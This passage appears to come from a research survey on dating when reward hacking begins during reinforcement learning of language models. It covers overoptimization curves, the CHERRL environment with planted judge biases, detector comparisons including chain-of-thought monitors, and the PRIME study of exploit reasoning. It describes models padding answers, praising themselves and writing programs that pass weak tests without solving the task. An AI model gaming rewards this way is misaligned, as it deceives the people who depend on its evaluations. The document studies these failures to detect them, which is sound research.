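where $R$ is 0 for the starting model and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores. The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta$ governs how fast the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to answers unlike those the proxy saw in its own training. A proxy may learn, for example, that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length when the answers are already too long.

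The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Gold reward returns to its starting value where $\alpha - \beta\log d = 0$, at $d_0 = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e \approx 2.7$ times as far out as the peak. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ and returns to zero at $d_0 = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$.

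The position of the peak is sensitive to $\beta$. In this example, the predicted peak moves to 3.6 if the fitted $\beta$ is 10% too high and to 5.9 if it is 10% too low. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxies, so the peak comes later with a larger proxy.

The amount of data used to train the proxy also matters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the KL divergence a proxy can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons it was trained on. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, would roughly double the safe divergence and raise $d$ by a factor of about 1.4. They tested the theory by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, so whether the rule holds in a training run remains open.

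The curve is also nearly flat around its peak. If $x$ is the distance as a fraction of $d^*$, gold reward as a fraction of its peak is $x(1-\ln x)$, which is about 95% or more from $x = 0.70$ to $x = 1.33$. In the example, this range runs from $d = 3.1$ to $d = 6.0$. If the gold score has a few per cent of noise, its highest reading can therefore fall almost anywhere in that range.

### Gap, peak and fall

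The divergence marker combines two events, the gap between proxy and gold reward reaching a set size and gold reward peaking, which can happen far apart in training. The same curves give a third marker, the point where gold reward falls below its starting value.

A gap between proxy and gold reward can open while gold reward is still rising. Suppose the proxy equals gold reward plus independent random error, both normally distributed, and the error has a quarter of the variance of the gold reward. Selecting answers by the proxy then partly favors answers whose error is positive, and Gao and colleagues show that gold reward rises by 0.8 for each unit of proxy reward. When proxy reward has risen by 5, gold reward has risen by 4. The gap keeps growing in such a run, but gold reward never peaks.

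Hacking can also grow alongside real progress. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the training checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks, so that the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives that correctness falls only when

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. Suppose that acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%. Hacks go from 4% to 18% of all answers, but correct answers also rise, from 36% to 42%. If acceptance then reaches 70% and half of the accepted answers are hacks, correct answers drop to 35%, below where they began. A 10-point gap marker fires during the first stretch, and the peak and fall markers only after it.

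An experiment with an exact gold reward shows how differently these markers can behave. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so they could compute exactly which features of a request determined each decision and score every explanation on whether it cited them. They trained the model for 150 steps against several flawed checkers.

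One checker gave credit if the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in a late example it cited eight features when three were enough. Proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, which triggered both the gap marker and the fall marker. Another checker did not distinguish between certain related features. With that checker, the exact score rose to 0.844 and the final gap was only 0.017.

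A third checker tested only whether the model named the right decision, which it already did. Proxy reward reached 1.000 almost at once, and in 137 of the 150 steps all the answers in a group scored the same, so the model learned nothing from those steps. The exact score ended at 0.714, within noise of its start. The gap between proxy reward and exact score was about 0.29, as wide as in the padding run, although the model had exploited nothing. A marker based only on the gap can't distinguish these two runs, which is one reason to require both a reward gap and visible use of a shortcut, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does.

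The gap marker also needs both rewards on the same scale. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. A small language model provided the training signal by choosing the better of two stories, and a larger one served as the gold judge. They rated each training checkpoint by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Because they computed the ratings under each judge separately, the difference between a proxy rating and a gold rating has no meaning, and only the peak and fall markers are available.

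In some runs, gold reward has no peak from which to date onset. If the proxy is too high by the same amount for every answer, it ranks answers exactly as the gold reward does, and training on it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to show that an imperfect proxy need not make gold reward rise and then fall. It also lists other possible courses, including an immediate decline, for which the peak marker puts onset at step 0.

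### From distance to training steps

Lead time is measured in steps, but the curve gives gold reward as a function of $d$, so converting between them depends on how fast the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the step number, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the step number. With a large enough penalty, $d$ levels off. The penalty hardly changed the relation between $d$ and gold reward, so its effect was similar to stopping the run early.

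If proxy reward equals $d$ on the example curve, the gap between proxy and gold reward reaches 0.5 at $d = 1.9$, when gold reward is at 79% of its peak. Setting proxy reward equal to $d$ is a simplification, since proxy reward grew only roughly linearly and the researchers could not fit it well. In one run, $d$ grows by 0.01 per step. In a second run, with a KL penalty, $d$ starts at the same speed but approaches a ceiling of 5, following $d = 5\,(1-e^{-t/500})$. An alarm set at $d = 3$ fires at step 300 without the penalty and step 458 with it.

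| Marker | $d$ | Onset step, no penalty | Lead time | Onset step, with penalty | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap reaches 0.5 | 1.9 | 192 | −108 | 242 | −216 |
| Gold reward peaks | 4.5 | 448 | +148 | 1,133 | +675 |
| Gold reward back at its start | 12.2 | 1,218 | +918 | never | none |

The alarm and the markers occur at the same distances in both runs, but the lead time to the peak is more than four times as long with the penalty. With a ceiling of 4, the run would never reach the peak, so it would be censored under that marker as well. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* compares its warning signal with events that include a gold peak, and such a comparison holds only for the training recipe that produced it.

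The same distance $d$ does not always correspond to the same degree of overoptimization. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), KL divergence grew about linearly without immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but a similar divergence accompanied severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion. Researchers therefore have to measure both $d$ and gold reward during the run.

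The effect of model size on when gold reward peaks is also unsettled. Gao and colleagues trained policies (the models being optimised) with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, though the larger policy took more steps to get there. Raychev and colleagues found the opposite order for judges that reason before they decide. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one with 4 billion around step 320, while two smaller ones peaked near the end of the 460 recorded steps. The two smaller policies may still have been improving when the record ended, so their runs are probably best treated as censored. The two studies used different training algorithms and reward models, and neither tested enough sizes to settle the question.

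### Hacks that an average hides

Gold reward is normally an average over many prompts, and a model can get worse on some of them while the average rises. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) looked for such cases in models about the size of GPT-2, trained on a public set of conversations. The study covers 61 checkpoint evaluations, which yield 31 transitions from one checkpoint to the next, and 1,920 single-prompt transitions. A local hack is a prompt on which the learned reward rises between two checkpoints while a Claude model's 1-to-10 rating of the answer falls.

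For one prompt about tax software, an earlier checkpoint recommended H&R Block and TurboTax, and the next one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while Claude's rating fell from 6 to 2.

Local hacks were most common under the most aggressive setting, which used PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also used by Gao and colleagues) with no KL penalty. They made up 37 of that setting's 256 prompt transitions, or 14.45%. The label checks only the direction of two scores, so this isn't the kind of hack rate used in the coding studies. Both scores moved in 120 of the 256 transitions, and if they had moved independently, about 34 would have been labelled as hacks by chance. The excess of three is too small to show that the setting caused hacking. Requiring the scores to move by at least 0.2 reduced the count across all settings from 127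 to 86.

In 3 of 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no hacking transition although individual prompts did. Local hacks made up 9.4% and 7.4% of prompt transitions in two of these settings, and 1 of 128 in the third. The same thing happened in the aggressive run between steps 600 and 1,000. The average learned reward fell and the average rating rose, the reverse of hacking, yet 12 of the 64 prompts met the definition of a local hack.

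An onset marker based on averages will therefore tend to fire later than one based on single prompts. But a marker that fires at the first local hack would do so almost immediately in most of these runs, because with 64 prompts and noisy ratings, the two scores will nearly always move in opposite directions on some prompt. A marker that fires when the share of prompts with local hacks rises above the level expected by chance would avoid both problems.

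Abahana also trained a model to forecast which prompts would show a local hack at the next checkpoint, using only measurements from before the transition. The model had an AUC of 0.821 and flagged 79% of the hacks, but local hacks made up only 6.6% of the test data, and only one in six of its flags was correct.

The forecasts may not generalize well to a new run. The training and test data share prompts, and more than half of the prompts had several local hacks, so the forecaster could partly learn which prompts are prone to them. Its strongest predictor was a high previous rating from Claude. An answer rated 9 can fall further than one rated 2, and a rating that is high by chance tends to drop at the next measurement even if the answers are no worse. The method gives at most one checkpoint of warning, typically a few hundred steps in these runs.

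### What a gold score costs

Gold scores are usually too expensive to train on. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Their gold judge was a stronger model from another company that cost about 20 times as much, so they ran it only on a test set, every 20 steps. In a medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, gold reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while proxy reward climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. In the science run, gold reward peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600.

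Recognizing a peak also takes longer when gold scores are widely spaced. Zhang and colleagues stopped jobs after two falls in a row. Under such a rule, with a score every 20 steps, a peak at step 240 is confirmed at step 280 at the earliest. In their simulation, evaluating at every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating at every 30% saved less than 1% because most falls were detected too late.

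*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses an even more expensive gold reward, the unanimous verdict of three frontier models on every criterion, computed every 25 steps for 300 prompts. It also tests a cheap substitute that needs no outside judge. The model in training writes answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the substitute is the difference between the probability of those answers with the criteria and without them. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted.

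In all four of their runs, this substitute peaked within 100 steps of the panel's gold reward, whereas proxy reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint. With a weak training judge, the substitute levelled off or reversed around the middle of the run. It is therefore an easy way to choose a checkpoint, but it can be off by up to 100 steps in either direction, which is too much to tell whether an alarm with a lead time of 50 steps came before or after the peak.

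### How errors in the gold score move the date

A gold judge that is too strict or too generous by a constant amount shifts the whole gold-reward curve up or down. As Yang and colleagues point out, this changes the size of the gap but can't make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises. The peak marker is therefore more robust to a constant bias than a gap marker is, but errors that change as the model's answers change can still distort the peak marker.

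Suppose the gold judge rewards some of the same tricks as the proxy, so that its score is 80% true quality and 20% proxy reward. With proxy reward equal to $d$ as before, the measured curve keeps its shape, but $\beta$ drops from 0.4 to 0.32 and the apparent peak moves from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 8.4$. If $d$ grows by 0.01 per step, the measured onset moves from step 448 to step 837, which overstates the lead time of any alarm by 389 steps. By the apparent peak, true quality has fallen 30% below its maximum.

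Shared errors of this kind are hard to rule out when the judges are related. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge and small judges came from the same model family, and the small judges were trained on the gold judge's labels. When the researchers compared two training methods using a different, larger judge from that family, the method that usually won under the gold judge won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to confirm the ranking. The scores from Abahana's two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions. Most of these movements were small, and with a tolerance of 0.05 points the number fell to 5.

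The question put to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when the training judge was strong, frontier models rated the trained model above the starting model if they graded against the criteria, but preferred the starting model if they judged overall quality without the criteria. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A marker that dates onset by a fall in gold score would therefore record an onset in this run if the gold score measured overall quality, but not if it came from grading against the criteria.

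## Reward gap and shortcut use together: the CHERRL runs

A wide gap between proxy and gold reward doesn't prove that a model is reward hacking, and errors in the gold score can shift the estimated onset by hundreds of steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tries to avoid both problems with CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), a test environment that adds a reward bonus for one known trick. The paper dates the start of hacking to the step where the reward gap and the use of that trick have both passed a threshold.

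### A judge with a planted bias

In CHERRL, a language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. This clean score serves as the gold reward. A second judge looks for one feature in the answer and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on the sum

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs.

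The researchers planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias rewards certain words, such as "empower", or a "feel free" closing phrase. The tone bias rewards warm closing remarks, the self-praise bias rewards answers that praise themselves, and the format bias rewards a rigid three-part structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. The prompts came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

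The eight runs tested each of four biases on two datasets, and the model learned to hack in six of them. It never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, so those runs are censored. The researchers suspect that the rewarded features are too rare there for the model to find in the time available.

The proxy reward is the clean score plus a bonus, so the gap between them is exactly the bonus. If the clean judge scores an answer 0.2 too high, the proxy rises by the same amount and the gap doesn't change. Errors in the clean score would still affect a marker based on a peak or fall in that score. When two of the authors scored outputs from 24 training steps by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is about the size of the gaps the onset rule is meant to detect, although random errors shrink when averaged over many outputs.

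### The onset rule

At each step $t$, the researchers subtract the clean score from the proxy reward for each of the $N_t$ outputs and average the results. Because the two rewards differ only by the bonus, this mean gap equals

$$G(t) = \alpha\,\frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_{N_t}}{N_t}$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if output $i$ earned the bonus and 0 otherwise.

They also compute $M(t)$, the percentage of top-scoring outputs (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) that show the trick. They detect the trick with a fixed set of text patterns. Steps with 20 or fewer top-scoring outputs get no value for $M$. The researchers then smooth both series by averaging each step with the two before and two after it.

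Three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%) make 12 pairs. For each pair, the candidate onset is the first step at which both smoothed values meet their thresholds. The reference onset is the most common of the 12 candidates or, if there is a tie, the earliest of the tied candidates. The interval around it runs from the earliest candidate to the latest.

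The gap threshold is in effect a threshold on the share of outputs that use the trick. The trick adds 0.5 to an output's proxy reward, so a mean gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs earned the bonus. The other two thresholds correspond to 20% and 24%.

The trick tends to be more common among top-scoring outputs than among all outputs, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach 0.99, while an answer without it needs 0.99. Suppose that 10% of outputs use the trick, that 60% of those have a clean score of at least 0.49, and that 20% of the other outputs have a clean score of at least 0.99. Out of every 100 outputs, 6 with the trick and 18 without it are top-scoring, so $M$ is 25%. That meets three of the four share thresholds, but the mean gap is 0.05, which meets none of the gap thresholds.

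The researchers define reward hacking as a growing bias while true quality stays flat or falls, but their onset rule checks only whether the bias is growing, not whether the clean score has stopped rising. A run in which the answers were still improving could therefore receive an onset date.

Taking the most frequent candidate as the onset also favours early dates. If the share passes 30% before the gap reaches 0.08, each pair's date depends only on the gap. The 12 pairs then produce three dates, four times each, and the tie-break picks the earliest. The reference onset was the earliest candidate in five of the six hacking runs and one step later in the sixth.

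When no shortcut has been planted, nobody knows which trick to count. Mahmoud and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on knowing this. At each checkpoint, they took the grading criteria that the training judge newly accepted as met and calculated what share of them, weighted by importance, all three models on their gold panel rejected. Over a medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, while it stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong judge. An onset marker built on this measure would have to be based on a rise, because a fixed 30% threshold would have dated onset in the weak-judge run to the first measurement.

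### Six onset dates

| Run | Reference onset | Interval | Width in steps | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68 to 79 | 11 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91 to 95 | 4 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115 to 161 | 46 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301 to 443 | 142 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460 to 466 | 6 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478 to 492 | 14 | 0.53 |

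The researchers explain the order of the dates by the odds ratio, which compares how often good answers (clean score above 0.5) and poor answers used the trick during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones used it, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, for a ratio of 2.25. The researchers argue that a trick with a high ratio spreads early because training reinforces it along with good answers.

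The rank correlation between the ratio and the onset date is −0.83, but with six runs, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time. The ratio also depends on the period measured. Over the first 30 steps, it was 1.01 for the format run and 0.78 for the HealthBench lexical run. This reverses their order, even though the lexical trick took hold 210 steps earlier.

How common the trick is at the start could matter more than its odds ratio, which is 1 whether the trick appears in 1% of both good and poor answers or in 30% of both. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often a model produced each worthless pattern before reinforcement learning by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs with hacking, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product, and hacking began sooner roughly in proportion to that product. The CHERRL judge adds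 the bonus whenever it detects the trick, so the equivalent number there is the trick's starting rate.

Real judges have several weaknesses at once, and a model may switch between them. Lyu and colleagues started six runs with two planted patterns each. In three of them, the second pattern passed the onset threshold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end. A text search written for only the first pattern would date its takeover but miss the second pattern's.

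### Why the format run is so sensitive

The format run has an interval of 142 steps because the trick spread slowly. Its share rose from 20% to 30% between steps 171 and 311. In the HealthBench lexical run, the share rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. If both followed a logistic curve, the odds of using the trick doubled about every 180 steps in the format run and every 7 steps in the lexical run.

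These speeds account for most of the difference between the intervals. Going from 16% to 24% of outputs, the distance between the lowest and highest gap thresholds, would take about 131 steps in the format run and 5 in the lexical run. The reported intervals are 142 and 4 steps wide, respectively.

The researchers attribute the slow climb to the difficulty of the format. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly to use it, the model succeeded in 66% of 300 trials, compared with 95% to 100% for the other tricks. This difficulty may explain why use of the format rose more slowly, but not why it stayed low, since a model with that success rate could still use the format in far more than 30% of its answers.

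The format is also harder to identify. Good answers often contain numbered or bulleted lists of three, so the text patterns exclude those lists and match only answers with an explicit three-part framework, such as exactly three section headers. The choice of what to count affects the onset date more in a run where use of the format rises slowly.

Under the onset rule, the format trick started earlier with a larger bonus, but it spread at nearly the same speed. The reference onset was step 316 with a bonus of 0.3 and step 262 with a bonus of 1.0. The trick's share reached 20% at steps 171 and 169, respectively, and 30% at steps 311 and 312. The earlier onset may therefore come partly from the reward gap, which is larger for a larger bonus even if the model uses the trick no more often. In both runs, the latest candidate onset is known only to be after step 360, so the strictest threshold pairs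 are censored.

### Checking the dates by eye

To check whether people could see the trick around the reference dates, five of the authors labelled 120 outputs without knowing which training step each came from. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The result means that people who know the definition of a trick label it consistently. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the trick became common at the reference step, or that 0.08 is a better gap threshold than 0.12. The annotators had also designed the environment, and outsiders might label some outputs differently.

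Another audit of the same runs compares outputs from before, around and after the reference interval. Two authors rated top-scoring outputs 0 (trick absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (dominant), and a third author settled disagreements.

| Run | Mean score before | Around onset | After | Showing the trick before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 100% |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 30% |
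| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 70% |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 90% |
| HealthBench, lexical | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 100% |

The score rose from the first period to the last in five of the six runs, which roughly supports the reference dates. Judging from the percentages, each period seems to have had only ten samples per run, so small differences mean little. The two annotators agreed on 97% of the outputs in each HealthBench run but only 57% in the format run.

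In most of the runs, nearly all the sampled outputs already showed some trace of the trick 10 to 30 steps before the interval began. This is partly because the sample was drawn from top-scoring outputs, where the bonus concentrates examples of the trick, and because a single cue is enough for a score of 1. Even so, a marker based on the first instance of the trick would give a much earlier date in these runs. The researchers therefore describe their reference as the onset of "stable high-reward shortcut exploitation" rather than the first appearance of a trick.

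### Scoring detectors by point and by interval

The researchers used the six dates to test automatic detectors. Their own, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), is a language model with tools for reading and analysing training logs. It has access to the prompts, answers, grading criteria and proxy rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonus. When it succeeded, the agent compared early and late outputs, formed a hypothesis about the trick, measured how common the trick was at several steps, and narrowed down when it spread.

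The comparison included Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models. It also included a chain-of-thought monitor, a language model that reads the reasoning the trained model writes before its answers. The monitor read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and had no access to scores.

Point distance is the number of steps between a detector's date and the reference onset. Interval distance is zero if the date falls inside the interval. Otherwise, it is the number of steps from the date to the nearer end of the interval.

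| Detector | Total point distance | Total interval distance | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |

RHDA ranks first on both measures. It did much better than Claude Code running on the same Qwen model, so its advantage does not come from the model alone. The format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps in RHDA's point distance and none of its interval distance.

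Sonnet and Opus have nearly the same point distance, but Opus has a much larger interval distance. In the format run, Sonnet chose step 437, 136 steps after the reference but still inside the interval. Opus chose step 121, 180 steps before the interval starts. The monitor's totals are lower than Haiku's only because they exclude the three runs the monitor missed. Its average point distance in the other three was 72 steps, compared with 70 for Haiku over all six.

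Neither measure distinguishes early dates from late ones, though that difference matters for a warning. If we treat RHDA's dates as alarms, their lead times depend on which end of the interval we count as onset.

| Run | RHDA's date (Qwen3.5-plus) | Lead time to earliest candidate | Lead time to latest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 482 | −4 | +10 |
| VerInstruct, format | 383 | −82 | +60 |
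| VerInstruct, lexical | 132 | −17 | +29 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 454 | +6 | +12 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 86 | +5 | +9 |
| HealthBench, tone | 75 | −7 | +4 |
| Mean | | −16.5 | +20.7 |

The alarm comes after the earliest candidate onset in four of the six runs and before the latest candidate onset in all six. The swing is largest in the format run, from 82 steps late to 60 steps early, even though only the thresholds in the onset rule differ.

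These lead times are hypothetical, because RHDA reads the log after training and can use later outputs to confirm that a trick persisted. A live detector would have to wait for that evidence. The agent's onset dates also varied between trials. With the 397B model, one trial put the onset in the VerInstruct lexical run at step 115, while the reported result is step 157.

Detecting reward hacking is easier than dating its onset. When run on another model, Qwen3-235B, RHDA correctly recognised hacking in the VerInstruct lexical run, but it compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It dated onset to the last one, step 631, 515 steps after the reference onset. RHDA made similar mistakes in several runs when limited to a few tool calls.

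### An alarm 146 steps early

In the VerInstruct self-praise run, the chain-of-thought monitor put the start of hacking at step 332. The reference onset, which is also the earliest candidate, is step 478. The difference is an error of 146 steps under both distance measures, but it would count as 146 steps of warning under the lead-time formula.

There is some reason to take the alarm seriously. The monitor described the behaviour as "compliance signaling", and the researchers count declarations that the answer complies with the instructions as self-praise in this run. A model could plausibly reason about pleasing the judge before its answers show it. The two-author audit also found self-praise in every output it sampled from around steps 448 to 468, shortly before the interval, so self-praise was spreading before step 478. However, those samples don't show whether it had begun by step 332.

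The monitor's other results are less encouraging. It was 53 steps late in the VerInstruct lexical run and 18 steps early in the format run, and it flagged nothing in the three HealthBench runs, including the one with the same self-praise bias. The onset steps it reported also varied widely between repeated trials. It read only three outputs per step, so a trick present in 5% of outputs would have had a 14% chance of appearing in any one check.

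The rule for combining the checks makes false early dates more likely, because the monitor reports the earliest suspicious step that later steps support. If it wrongly flags one clean step in ten and makes ten checks before hacking begins, it has a 65% chance of at least one false flag. Once real hacking starts, later checks can appear to support that flag.

This single alarm is therefore weak evidence of a warning. Running the monitor on training without the bonus would show how often it raises an alarm by step 332 anyway. If it rarely does, the alarm in the self-praise run more likely reflects an early change in the model.

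### A fall in performance compared with what?

The researchers also trained a model on each dataset with the clean score alone and tested every final model on outside benchmarks. IFBench measures how well models follow instructions. Arena-Hard is a general test in which a language model compares answers in pairs.

| Reward used in training | IFBench (VerInstruct runs) | Arena-Hard (VerInstruct runs) | HealthBench (HealthBench runs) | Arena-Hard (HealthBench runs) |
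|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Lexical bonus | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Format bonus | 27.3 | 7.0 | no hacking | no hacking |
| Tone bonus | no hacking | no hacking | 43.2 | 10.7 |

On HealthBench, the models trained with the lexical and tone bonuses ended 1.6 and 0.4 points above the starting model, so a performance marker that compares final scores with the starting score would show no drop in either run. Both models still improved less than the model trained on the clean score, finishing 3.0 and 4.2 points below it. The self-praise model ended below both the starting model and the clean-score model.

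On Arena-Hard, the lexical and tone models trained on HealthBench data scored within half a point of the starting model. With VerInstruct data, the Arena-Hard score fell from 10.3 to 8.5 under the clean reward and rose to 10.5 under the self-praise bonus. A marker based on this benchmark would show a drop in the clean-reward run and none in the hacking run. The researchers suggest that the model comparing the answers may reward some of the same tricks as the biased judge.

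A model's score can also fall below its starting value because of training on a narrow kind of task. On WritingBench, a test of writing, the starting model scored 4.5. The model trained on the clean HealthBench score got 4.1 and the lexical and tone models got 4.0, so most of the drop occurred without any hacking.

Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. The IFBench scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 300. If the test had 300 questions, the clean run's gain of 1.6 points is only five more correct answers.

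Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar dependence in their medical runs, which had no planted bias. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200, but by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain over the starting model. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316 by the last checkpoint.

To use a clean run as the comparison, a developer has to train a second model and test both at the same steps, because final scores don't show when a fall began. The clean run also needs a reward without the flaw. In CHERRL, the researchers could remove the bonus, but a developer who doesn't know what the flaw is would have to use a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, and their strong judge still accepted some criteria that the gold panel rejected.

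## One warning signal against several onsets: the PRIME study

RHDA looks for a trick in the outputs of a finished run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, look for an earlier change in how a model answers questions about a fixed set of programs, while its hack rate is still low. They call the ability they measure PRIME (unrelated to the company Prime Intellect) and report about 40 steps of warning. But the alarm came after two other events the paper dates, a peak in gold reward and an early exploit.

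### The training run

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. It is one of six open-weight coding models from Alibaba, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (Hui, Yang et al., 2024, *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*). By late 2026 it is old and fairly weak. A stronger model might already answer the questions well when training starts, and the alarm would then sound at step 0.

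The proxy reward is the share of tests that a program passes in an incomplete test harness. Three weaknesses in this harness each let a program earn the reward without solving the problem. The gold reward is the share of tests passed in a complete harness. The model sees only the problem statement, which doesn't mention the tests or their weaknesses. Each rollout falls into one of four groups based on its two scores.

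| Outcome | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Robust honest solution | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| Narrow honest solution | at least 0.8 | between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Hack | at least 0.8 | below 0.1 |
| Ordinary failure | below 0.8 | any |

Labeling programs by score alone can misclassify a bug as a hack. So when Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on standard coding benchmarks, they had a language model judge which programs were cheating. Its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81).

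The 0.1 limit in the PRIME study probably keeps most honest mistakes from being counted as hacks. If the proxy tests make up at least an eighth of the complete harness, a program that honestly passes 80% of them scores at least 0.1 on the gold reward, so it can't count as a hack.

The problems come from *CodeContests+* (2025), whose developers checked the tests against up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. Gaps in these tests would mostly inflate the scores of partly correct programs, so they would distort the date of the gold peak more than the date of outright hacking.

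### Three questions about a fixed solution

At each checkpoint, the researchers show the model the same tasks with the same submitted solutions and ask three questions about each. The model doesn't see any scores or test results. Its answers measure three components of PRIME:

- Correctness self-assessment: does the solution solve the task?
- Proxy recognition: would a limited evaluator accept the solution, and what might it check or miss?
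- Exploit reasoning: is there a concrete way for the solution to pass the evaluator while failing the task?

Two language model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each answer from 0 to 5. When the researchers grouped the scores as "high" (4 or 5) or "not high", the judges agreed with each other in 94% of audited cases and with human annotators in 92%.

The combined score uses only the solutions that are hacks. If $D$ is this fixed set and $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the scores for the three components, then

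$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[C_{i,t} \ge 4 \text{ and } P_{i,t} \ge 4 \text{ and } E_{i,t} \ge 4\right]$$

If the model's answers on 35 of 100 hacks score high on all three components, $\Phi$ is 0.35. Because the solutions stay the same, a rise in $\Phi$ reflects a change in the model, not in the programs it writes. But computing $\Phi$ requires a collection of hacks, so a developer has to know at least some of the exploits in advance.

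Two of the questions also give the model a hint by mentioning a limited evaluator. The researchers found that 32.7% of the exploit reasoning appeared only in the answers, not in the reasoning the model writes during training. They take this as a sign that written reasoning understates what the model can work out, but the hint may account for some of the difference.

### Three onsets and four alarms

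Correctness self-assessment passed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, proxy recognition at 47 and exploit reasoning at 103. The combined score passed its threshold of 0.35 at about step 124.

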